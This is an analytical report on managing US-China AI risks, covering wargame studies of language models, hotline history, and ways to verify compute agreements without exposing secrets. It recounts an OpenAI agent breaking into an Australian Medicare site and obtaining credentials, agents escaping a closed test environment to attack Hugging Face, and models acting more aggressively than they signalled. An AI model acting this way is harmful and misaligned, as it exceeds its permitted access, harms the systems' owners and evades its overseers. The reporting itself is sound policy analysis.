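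The models could signal to each other every turn, but this did little to limit escalation. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once the game reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but very aggressive in games with one. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

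Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models selected the threat or use of nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, and most of these were threats. A version of Gemini selected actual use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time.

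Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne counts any game with at least one nuclear move, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average. A 1.9 per cent chance on each of 16 independent turns would give about a 26 per cent chance of at least one nuclear move in a game. That is still well below the 79 per cent Payne reports for a different version of Gemini, so the design of the game probably matters a great deal too.

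These simulations are not good evidence of how real states would behave. Governments have been through many crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, while Payne's models escalated to tactical nuclear use in most of their games. The models had nothing real to lose in a nuclear strike, and every game ended with a winner. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning.

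The experiments are better evidence about the quality of a model's advice. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A commander who asks once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Armed forces could test a model for this inconsistency before they use it, but a hotline to the rival would not reveal the problem.

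### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, the agent was trying to find out how much the government spent on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried another government website and failed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

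| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the signals intelligence agency and take the site offline | 88 |
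| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach, which it discovered while searching billions of past training and test runs. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted that review. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The government took nine more days to pass the news from the mailbox to the prime minister's office. Government staff had at first rated the impact as low.

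Australia is an American ally, and the dispute led to an apology, a task force and a parliamentary hearing. If the agent had broken into a Chinese government system and China had noticed at once, Beijing might have had nearly 12 weeks to draw its own conclusions. A hotline call in the first eight weeks would not have helped much, because the American government could not have explained something OpenAI did not know.

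Suppose the victim of an intrusion thinks it equally likely that the rival government ordered it and that it was an accident, and calls that government on a hotline. A guilty government would deny all knowledge perhaps 95 per cent of the time. An innocent government that had heard nothing from its companies might do the same 90 per cent of the time. After a denial, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate rises only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

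A warning is much better evidence that an intrusion was accidental if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Suppose the intrusion is initially as likely to be deliberate as accidental. If innocent governments give such warnings 50 per cent of the time and guilty ones only 5 per cent, a warning lowers the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 50 to 9 per cent. Attackers could exploit this by reporting their own attacks as accidents. If guilty governments gave warnings 25 per cent of the time, the chance would fall only to 33 per cent, so a warning should come with evidence that the victim can check.

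Early warnings can also be wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and other means of logging in). The company later said, according to Mediafax, that the model had obtained some. An ally may accept such a correction as honest, but a suspicious rival may see it as proof that the first message was a lie. Even so, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the Australian hearing that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Anyone warning a rival should state clearly in the first message what they have not yet confirmed.

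OpenAI promised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help governments and developers work out how to identify and disclose such incidents. Such promises may not be enough. Al-Sayed points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that some recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them voluntarily. Like Triolo, she thinks a channel between governments needs domestic rules for AI companies.

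China has a similar problem. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid of revealing anything that might hurt their reputation (*Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, Khaleej Times, 2026). In October, researchers with roots in California reported that a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged some "unintended web-browsing behavior" but denied that it was deliberate or coordinated, and said it came from tests of other companies' models. In such cases, one company may run an agent on a model another company built, and possibly neither knows everything the agent did.

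### The record of hotlines

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the following year. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave both sides a written text and time to translate it.

The best evidence that the hotline could prevent a misunderstanding comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Soviet forces could watch whether the aircraft did what he had said. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria. In 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to tell President Carter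 that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops into the country, but Carter did not believe him.

A hotline can also help end a conflict it didn't prevent. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes how quickly fighting between India and Pakistan escalated in May 2025, when India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan. The two armies already had a hotline, and after several days their senior officers used it to arrange a ceasefire.

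All this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody can know whether Soviet commanders would have misread the American aircraft in the 1967 war if there had been no hotline. Governments also use hotlines most in the worst crises, so a simple comparison of crises with and without calls could make hotlines look harmful.

A message also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after giving Russia notice, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's warning radars, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could have ordered a nuclear strike. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox failed in a similar way, though much less was at stake.

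### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on Hainan without permission. American diplomats and commanders spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them, although the two countries had agreed three years earlier to set up a hotline between their leaders. China released the 24 crew members after 11 days.

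In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry said that America had not created the right atmosphere for one. The refusal was political, so better equipment or more staff would not have prevented it.

Some Chinese officials have worried that reliable crisis channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China, just as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Beijing might object to an AI channel for the same reason if it thought the channel gave American companies an easy excuse for careless testing. But Chinese companies run AI agents too, so Beijing may one day need to make the same excuse.

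Neither incident led to war, so a missed call is not always disastrous. But both sides had time, because the aircraft had already collided and the balloon was already down when the calls began. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could keep escalating before anyone answered a call.

### The record of rules at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised not to stage mock attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. They also agreed on signals to show what a ship was about to do, and on yearly meetings of naval officers to review complaints.

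American officials later said that serious incidents had become less common after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. This is better evidence than the stories about hotlines, since incidents at sea happened often enough to count. But it doesn't prove that the agreement was responsible. Relations between the superpowers were improving in 1972, when they also signed their first agreements to limit nuclear weapons, and the navies might have behaved better anyway. The agreement also could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

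The naval rules could work partly because a captain could see whether another ship's guns were pointing at him. Jiang proposes that neither country should let AI attack the other's nuclear command systems on its own, and Sisson would give people sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems or on other vital infrastructure. Compliance with these rules would be harder to check, because someone who detects an attack usually cannot tell whether a person approved it. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which the 2024 agreement in Peru did not provide.

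The yearly meetings would be easier to copy. American and Chinese specialists could review recent accidents together when nobody was under pressure to react, and learn what the other side's mistakes look like.

### Which routes a channel can close

A channel would be most useful after an AI agent accidentally breaks into an ordinary commercial or government system. The victim would have time to listen, and the developer would have records that could show what the agent was trying to do. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could serve this purpose, but only if companies detect and report such incidents within days rather than months.

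If an agent got into a nuclear command system, a company might not have time to search its records. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either country could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A call between leaders might give them some time, but it would be safer to keep agents away from such systems. Companies could help by testing agents without access to the open internet, though the attack on Hugging Face began when agents escaped from a closed test environment.

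A communication channel can help correct a false report about something the rival has done, because the rival knows the truth. But a rival asked whether it had launched missiles would deny it whether or not it had, so independent sensors are better protection than a phone call, as they were during the 1979 false alarm. A channel is more valuable beforehand, for announcing missile tests and exercises that an AI system might mistake for an attack.

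Officials cannot communicate fast enough to interrupt an exchange of attacks that is over in seconds. Only limits set in advance can do that, such as a rule that an automated defence may block an intruder but may not strike back without a person's approval. A country can adopt this rule by itself and still protect its networks. A hotline could then help officials prevent a second exchange.

A hotline helps least when a government finds its own forces compromised, because that government will probably not call. A government can reduce the pressure to attack in that situation by keeping backup systems that do not depend on the same software. It would also help if both sides promised not to infiltrate the AI systems that support each other's nuclear forces, but their spies would have to give up some of their most valuable targets, and neither government could easily tell whether the other had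 kept its promise.

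## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A government could promise to leave its rival's networks alone, or to train no AI model above a certain size, but its rival would want proof. Asked whether America would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as an example of an old problem in diplomacy. Inspections could provide proof, but inspectors who can tell whether a country is cheating usually learn other things about it too.

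### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom limit their weapons because monitoring that would catch cheating can also expose military secrets. Fear of cheating alone can't explain the rarity, they argue, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival look. Monitoring has to give the rival a good chance of catching a violation without revealing so much that the rival would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the deal. Suppose a ban needs monitoring that catches at least 60 per cent of violations, but access that catches more than 40 per cent would also show the rival how to win a war. Then no level of access will satisfy both sides.

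Coe and Vaynman express the need for transparency as a formula. Let λ be the chance that secret work produces the weapon before the next monitoring report, and τ the chance that monitors detect the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward for complying. G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if

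[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 3, G is 8 and k is 0.2. If secret work has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding between reports, monitors need only an 11 per cent chance of detecting it. If its chance of success is 30 per cent, they need a 62 per cent chance of detecting it. If its chance of success is above 40 per cent, even certain detection comes too late.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. But they assume that secret work rarely succeeds before the other side can react, which is a safer assumption for battleships than for software. Their model also supports Aschenbrenner's point that a complete ban on a weapon is harder to keep than a high limit, because a ban needs closer monitoring.

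Their historical cases illustrate the trade-off in practice. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed America would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that the programmes were over, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit battleships, because spies could watch shipyards without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could count for itself. These cases are good evidence that negotiators worried about the trade-off, but three settings are too few to establish how often it is the deciding factor.

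### Two tests for a technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors have to see more to catch a violation when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more by accident when the technology is deeply built into the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 military technologies on these two factors.

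| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right-hand corner, the "dead zone." Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s show why agreements fail there. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add America's space shuttle to the list of banned weapons, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Americans said the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to prove it.

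Vaynman and Volpe say that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This is an extrapolation, because their data exclude technologies, such as the microprocessor, that only form part of a weapon or improve one. Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos and looked different from the space rockets, so America stopped demanding inspections. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can also make arms control possible.

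Since AI in general fails both tests, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use it instead of what they possess. Governments could then judge visible actions, but only after the harm had occurred. This may be acceptable for a cyberattack on a company, but it would not protect a state against a rival that has already gained a decisive advantage.

Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would pass both tests, even though AI in general would not. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites could detect without revealing anything new to a rival. States could also keep the computers that train such a system apart from those that run military AI, so that inspecting one would reveal little about the other. In a footnote, they concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

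Satellites can find data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. The same hall can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. In a 1967 document that Vaynman and Volpe quote, an American official said that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant but could not usually tell what went on inside without inspecting it. Very large training runs are therefore more like nuclear material than missiles, because their purpose is hard to recognise but they take place at a limited number of expensive sites. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because a nuclear plant held few secrets about anything else. A leading AI company's computers hold far more, including models that businesses and armed forces already use.

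### What the methods can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a country produced its declared models as it reported, and that those models have the properties the agreement requires. They must also make sure that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large stock of chips hidden elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same tasks. The table combines the main methods from both papers.

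| Method | What it checks | What the other side learns | Can it work today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips stay in place | The number of chips and the layout of the site | Yes, with access | Chips that nobody declared |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Perhaps only the general location | No, chips need better security | Theft of the chip's secret key |
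| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Little, if the analysis is confidential | No | Untrustworthy suppliers and insecure chips |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Little, if the analysis is confidential | No, it needs development | Tampering, or work that bypasses the taps |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity matches the declared work | Little from the meters, more from re-running the work | No, technical problems remain | Forbidden work that imitates permitted work |
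| Limits on data links | Whether a group of chips can join a large training run | Almost nothing about the code | Probably, with small changes to existing equipment | Training that needs little communication |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Whatever the staff disclose | Yes | Loyal or frightened staff, or very few people who know |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Whatever spies can find | Yes | Good concealment, and evidence that is hard to share |

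Several of these methods must start with self-reporting, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that it does not replace outside checks.

The hardware methods could ease the trade-off, because a machine can examine a secret and report only whether its owner has complied. As Lawfare describes the general idea, one country runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the program and the data were the right ones.

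*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, applies this to a data centre in several steps:

1. Simple devices tap the cables between the chips and turn the traffic into short codes. A code reveals nothing about the original record, but no one can later alter the record without the code ceasing to match.
2. The foreign verifier receives the codes, and the owner of the data centre keeps the records.
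3. The verifier picks some codes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching records into a sealed computer with no outside connections.
4. The computer checks the records and gives an answer in a form that both sides agreed in advance.

Each country would rely only on critical chips it had made itself. The devices would fit existing data centres, and the draft gives a hoped-for cost of less than a tenth that of the hardware they monitor. But people or cameras would have to guard the devices permanently.

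Random checks can detect cheating even if they cover very little of the work. If 1 per cent of a data centre's records show forbidden activity, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those records. If the cheating country cuts the share to 0.1 per cent, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. The draft adds that a country cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, so even a modest chance of exposure may deter it.

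False alarms may be harder to deal with than missed violations. Under the draft, checks would cover millions of pieces of work a day. If harmless faults spoil one check in 100,000, a million checks a day would produce ten unexplained mismatches. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a real cheat blame a harmless fault. The draft proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. The owner of the work would disclose more at each stage until both sides know whether it was an error.

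None of this is ready for use against a determined state. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft design by the researcher Cankaya, who cautions that many pieces still need extensive work. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the hardware methods until research has progressed substantially, but think whistleblower programmes and other methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most methods needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, take snapshots of its memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

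Checking what a model can do is a separate problem. A country could let its rival test a model inside a protected part of a chip, so that the rival sees the scores but cannot copy the model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand an attack by a state. The tests are also still unreliable, so even a perfectly secure chip could only prove that a model had passed a test that might miss a dangerous capability.

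### Sending people instead

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for new technology, because they could send human inspectors into each other's labs. It credits the idea, which it calls "whole-lab inspection", to Dan Hendrycks, the co-author of MAIM.

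The inspectors would be able to read, but not change, a company's messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They would work alongside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes, so they would mainly need to grant access. Inspectors could then check compliance with rules that can't be verified by metering power use, such as a ban on AI systems that design their successors without human help. They could also look at the data a company uses to refine a finished model, and see whether the company is trying to improve safety or a forbidden skill.

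Inspecting a whole lab makes compliance easier to check but exposes most of the lab's secrets. AI Frontiers argues that companies' secrets are already easy to steal, through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs, so inspections would expose little that a rival could not get anyway. If that is true, inspections would sacrifice much less secrecy than they seem to. But the argument is weaker for a company that has tightened its security, and an inspector would get everything sooner and with less effort than a spy.

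AI Frontiers also points out that Russian and American inspectors used to count each other's nuclear warheads. Counting warheads does not teach inspectors how to build one, whereas a company's code and training records are the instructions for building its model. If an inspector brought home a method that made training three times as efficient, his country could cheat on the agreement with a third as many hidden chips. The inspections would also show each government what to sabotage.

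Classified projects are another obstacle. In a forum discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one commenter objected that inspectors would have no access to classified sites and that national security agencies would resist granting it. Another replied that governments could track chips to make sure no secret site had enough to matter.

Tracking new chips is relatively easy. According to the UN brief, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Its production records and its customers' sales records would show roughly how many chips exist, and inspectors could compare that total with the number they had seen. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a country could link many small sites to do the work of a large one. Chips that companies sold before tracking began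 are harder to track. If a country has two million chips and inspectors can account for 99.5 per cent of them, 10,000 are missing.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose each of those 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them about 290 days, and one of 10^24 would take less than three days.

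The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits near the bottom of this range. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites.

Better algorithms shorten a breakout. If their efficiency triples each year, after two years a developer needs a ninth as many operations to get the same result.

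| Training run | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 290 days | 8 years | 495 years |
| The same result with algorithms two years better | 32 days | 322 days | 55 years |
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 29 days | 5 years |
| The same result with algorithms two years better | 8 hours | 3 days | 201 days |

Inspectors are unlikely to catch a violation that lasts three days, but such a violation would not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the cap. They set the cap low because, they admit, nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. If a dangerous system needed 10^26 operations, a cheat would have to keep training for about 287 days after crossing the cap.

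The limit on chips gives inspectors more time to catch a violation than the cap on training does. A country that hid 10,000 chips in one place would have 625 times as many as the treaty allows at an unmonitored site. It would start breaking the treaty while gathering the chips, possibly long before it trained anything. To stay within the limit at each site, it would have to spread the chips across 625 sites, which would slow training and involve more people who might talk.

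The treaty still requires inspectors to catch smaller violations than Baker and colleagues' methods are designed to find. Those methods are meant to detect thousands of chips running for several months, but 2,000 chips running for three months perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the treaty's cap. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first, with better hardware replacing some of the inspections later.

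### Progress that leaves little trace

Even if all these figures are right, chip monitoring may not work for long. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that limits on the links between servers may do little to slow reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the machines involved don't need to exchange much data. Scher and Thiergart also see advances in distributed training, which spreads the work over many sites, as a core difficulty for verification. If training can be spread out in this way, even quite small data centres might need inspectors, which would put more companies' secrets at risk.

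Better algorithms are a deeper problem because researchers can find them without a large data centre. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because progress in one could make up for limits on another. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the draft treaty's cap would have to fall from 10^24 operations to about 10^23 within two years to keep the permitted models from getting better. It would reach 10^22 after a little over four years, and 16 chips can perform that many operations in 18 days. No inspector could watch every group of 16 chips, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

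They would therefore also ban some research, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. If this slowed the improvement in algorithms to 20 per cent a year, the same hundredfold gain would take about 25 years. But a research ban is especially hard to check without exposing secrets. A forbidden idea may exist only in a few people's heads and some short experiments, and an inspector who understands it well enough to recognise it can take that knowledge back to their own country. Governments would also have to decide which questions scientists may study, which is much harder than counting chips.

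Supporters of an agreement can reply that inspectors need not catch everything, since restraint in a trust dilemma doesn't require certainty about the rival. A new idea threatens another country only when someone uses it to build a powerful system, which may still take many chips. Inspectors need to find a dangerous project while there is still time to stop it. Suppose they need 60 days to find a hidden site and governments need another 30 to respond. They would stop a 290-day training run with more than six months to spare. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the same run would take 96 days after one year, leaving less than a week to spare. After two years it would take 32 days and finish before the inspectors found the site.

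## How an agreement could keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage

To gain a decisive advantage, a rival has to pull far ahead in AI, stay ahead long enough to build weapons, and then overcome other countries' nuclear forces. An agreement could make each step less likely, although detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. If the chances of the three steps are, for example, 40, 50 and 20 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps succeed, the rival has a 4 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. An agreement that halved all three chances would cut this to 0.5 per cent. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because a government that cheats on one part of an agreement is likely to cheat on the rest.

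An agreement can make a rival's dominance less likely without relying on a country's own lead or on threats of force. It does this mostly by slowing the rival down and giving others time to respond. Five mechanisms could help: limits on development, early warning, protection of nuclear forces, shared benefits or a joint project, and common defences against theft. If the rival turns against the agreement, physical safeguards that it cannot quickly undo are the most likely to last.

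### Limits that bind both sides

A limit on AI development can make a lead less dangerous without closing it. If AI makes research three times as fast, a seven-month lead is worth 21 months of ordinary progress. If a rule keeps research at today's pace, the same lead is worth only seven months of progress. A cap on capability can close the lead, because the country behind can catch up while the leader waits at the cap. The leader would then lose its advantage, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty would give up America's technological lead.

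A limit works much better if it takes effect before AI does most of the research. If one side cheats while the other stands still, the cheat's gain is the pace of its secret project multiplied by the time until the other side restarts its own work. Suppose inspectors find the project after six months and the other side takes three more to restart. At half today's pace of research, the project would gain 4.5 months of progress, which is less than the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models. If the project had already automated its research and ran at five times today's pace, it would gain 45 months.

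One proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes from a non-profit, would restrict only the most dangerous AI capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires approval and oversight for training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban them. Countries would give up less under such a rule, so they would have less reason to cheat. But Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones.

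Slowing a shift in power also reduces the temptation to start a preventive war. If the rival acts in bad faith, the limit still helps as long as the other side finds out in time and can resume its own research. Resuming requires chips, staff and a government willing to restart the race, but not military force. A government that has told voters the race is over might hesitate for months, which would give the rival more time to pull ahead.

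### Early warning

Governments may find it easier to agree on when to slow down than on how fast to develop AI. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries choose warning signs in advance. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their tests, or unusual jumps in the use of computing power. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached a dangerous capability. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, does not expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

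If the rival ignores the signs, the value of the warning depends on what the other country can do in the time left. Suppose the rival needs 12 months to turn automated research into a decisive military capability. The signs appear after two months, and the other government takes three months to decide what to do. The remaining seven months are enough to secure its networks, disperse its missile trucks and speed up its own research, but not to build a submarine. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a national project track adversaries' progress and prepare detailed plans for emergencies, including an adversary's AGI. If such plans cut the decision time from three months to one, the government would have nine months left.

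Another note in Forethought's series suggests that America pause its frontier development for a month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft a treaty. The first talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear weapons took two and a half years, and dealt with missiles that both sides could count. A rival that did not pause could also use the month to catch up.

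A warning can increase the risk of war, because a government that learns its rival is months from dominance has a reason to attack. The warning should therefore also trigger a slowdown that this government can observe. A dishonest rival would avoid running the tests that might reveal a warning sign. Independent evaluators inside AI companies would help, but Wagman points out that they do not solve the problem of trust between two governments. Purchases of chips and electricity are harder to hide, though a jump in either may only mean that a chatbot has become popular.

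### Protecting nuclear forces

A country that falls behind in AI can still resist conquest if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments could therefore promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems. They could also limit missile interceptors and the sensors used to find submarines, and agree on waters where missile submarines may patrol undisturbed. In the opening example, cutting a leading rival's chance of overcoming the other side's nuclear forces from 20 to 5 per cent reduces its overall chance of dominance from 4 to 1 per cent, without any limit on AI.

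The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. It restricted missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both stay vulnerable to retaliation. It also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other means the other used to check compliance, a rule that Scher and colleagues borrow for their draft agreement. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice.

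A rival would find it fairly hard to cheat on limits on interceptors, because it would have to deploy large numbers of them where satellites could see them. A promise not to hack command systems would be much less reliable, because it is so hard to check. A country would be wise to add protections that do not depend on the rival's honesty, such as backup communications, decoys and more submarines at sea. Most of these measures would also make war less likely, since a government that is confident it can retaliate has less reason to attack first. But some protections, such as letting junior officers launch missiles, would raise the risk of an accidental war.

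Protecting nuclear forces doesn't fully meet the test of independence, because the rival holds back out of fear of nuclear retaliation. But that threat already exists, and unlike a threat to bomb data centres, it doesn't require anyone to strike first. Protecting these forces also does little against economic pressure or a series of small losses, and it leaves countries without nuclear weapons dependent on an ally.

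### Sharing the benefits

A state has less reason to race if it would still get part of the benefits after finishing second. With the final payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If sharing the benefits raised a state's payoff from 0 to 0.5 when it holds back and its rival races, that threshold would fall to one in five.

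The winner's promise to share future benefits is weakest when the loser needs it, because a rival that has just become dominant could stop sharing without penalty. Benefits that a country already holds are safer, such as chips in its own data centres, trained engineers and copies of recent models. They would also help it catch up, which makes a decisive advantage less likely but gives the leader a reason to refuse to share them.

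### A joint project

In a joint project, no member would control the most advanced AI alone. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, and the consortium would distribute the benefits. A rival in the consortium could pull ahead only by breaking the moratorium or taking over the project, so the plan would need much the same inspections as a treaty limiting development.

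Forethought proposes a less inclusive project, though its details are tentative. The founders would be America, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. America would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. All countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so America could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

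The model for this is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, so Intelsat is a better precedent for cooperation between allies than between rivals.

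This project would make it more likely that a rival gains a decisive advantage over China. It would pool the resources of nine rich countries, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and aim for at least a short monopoly on AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that countries outside such a project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it. It therefore proposes offering them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty.

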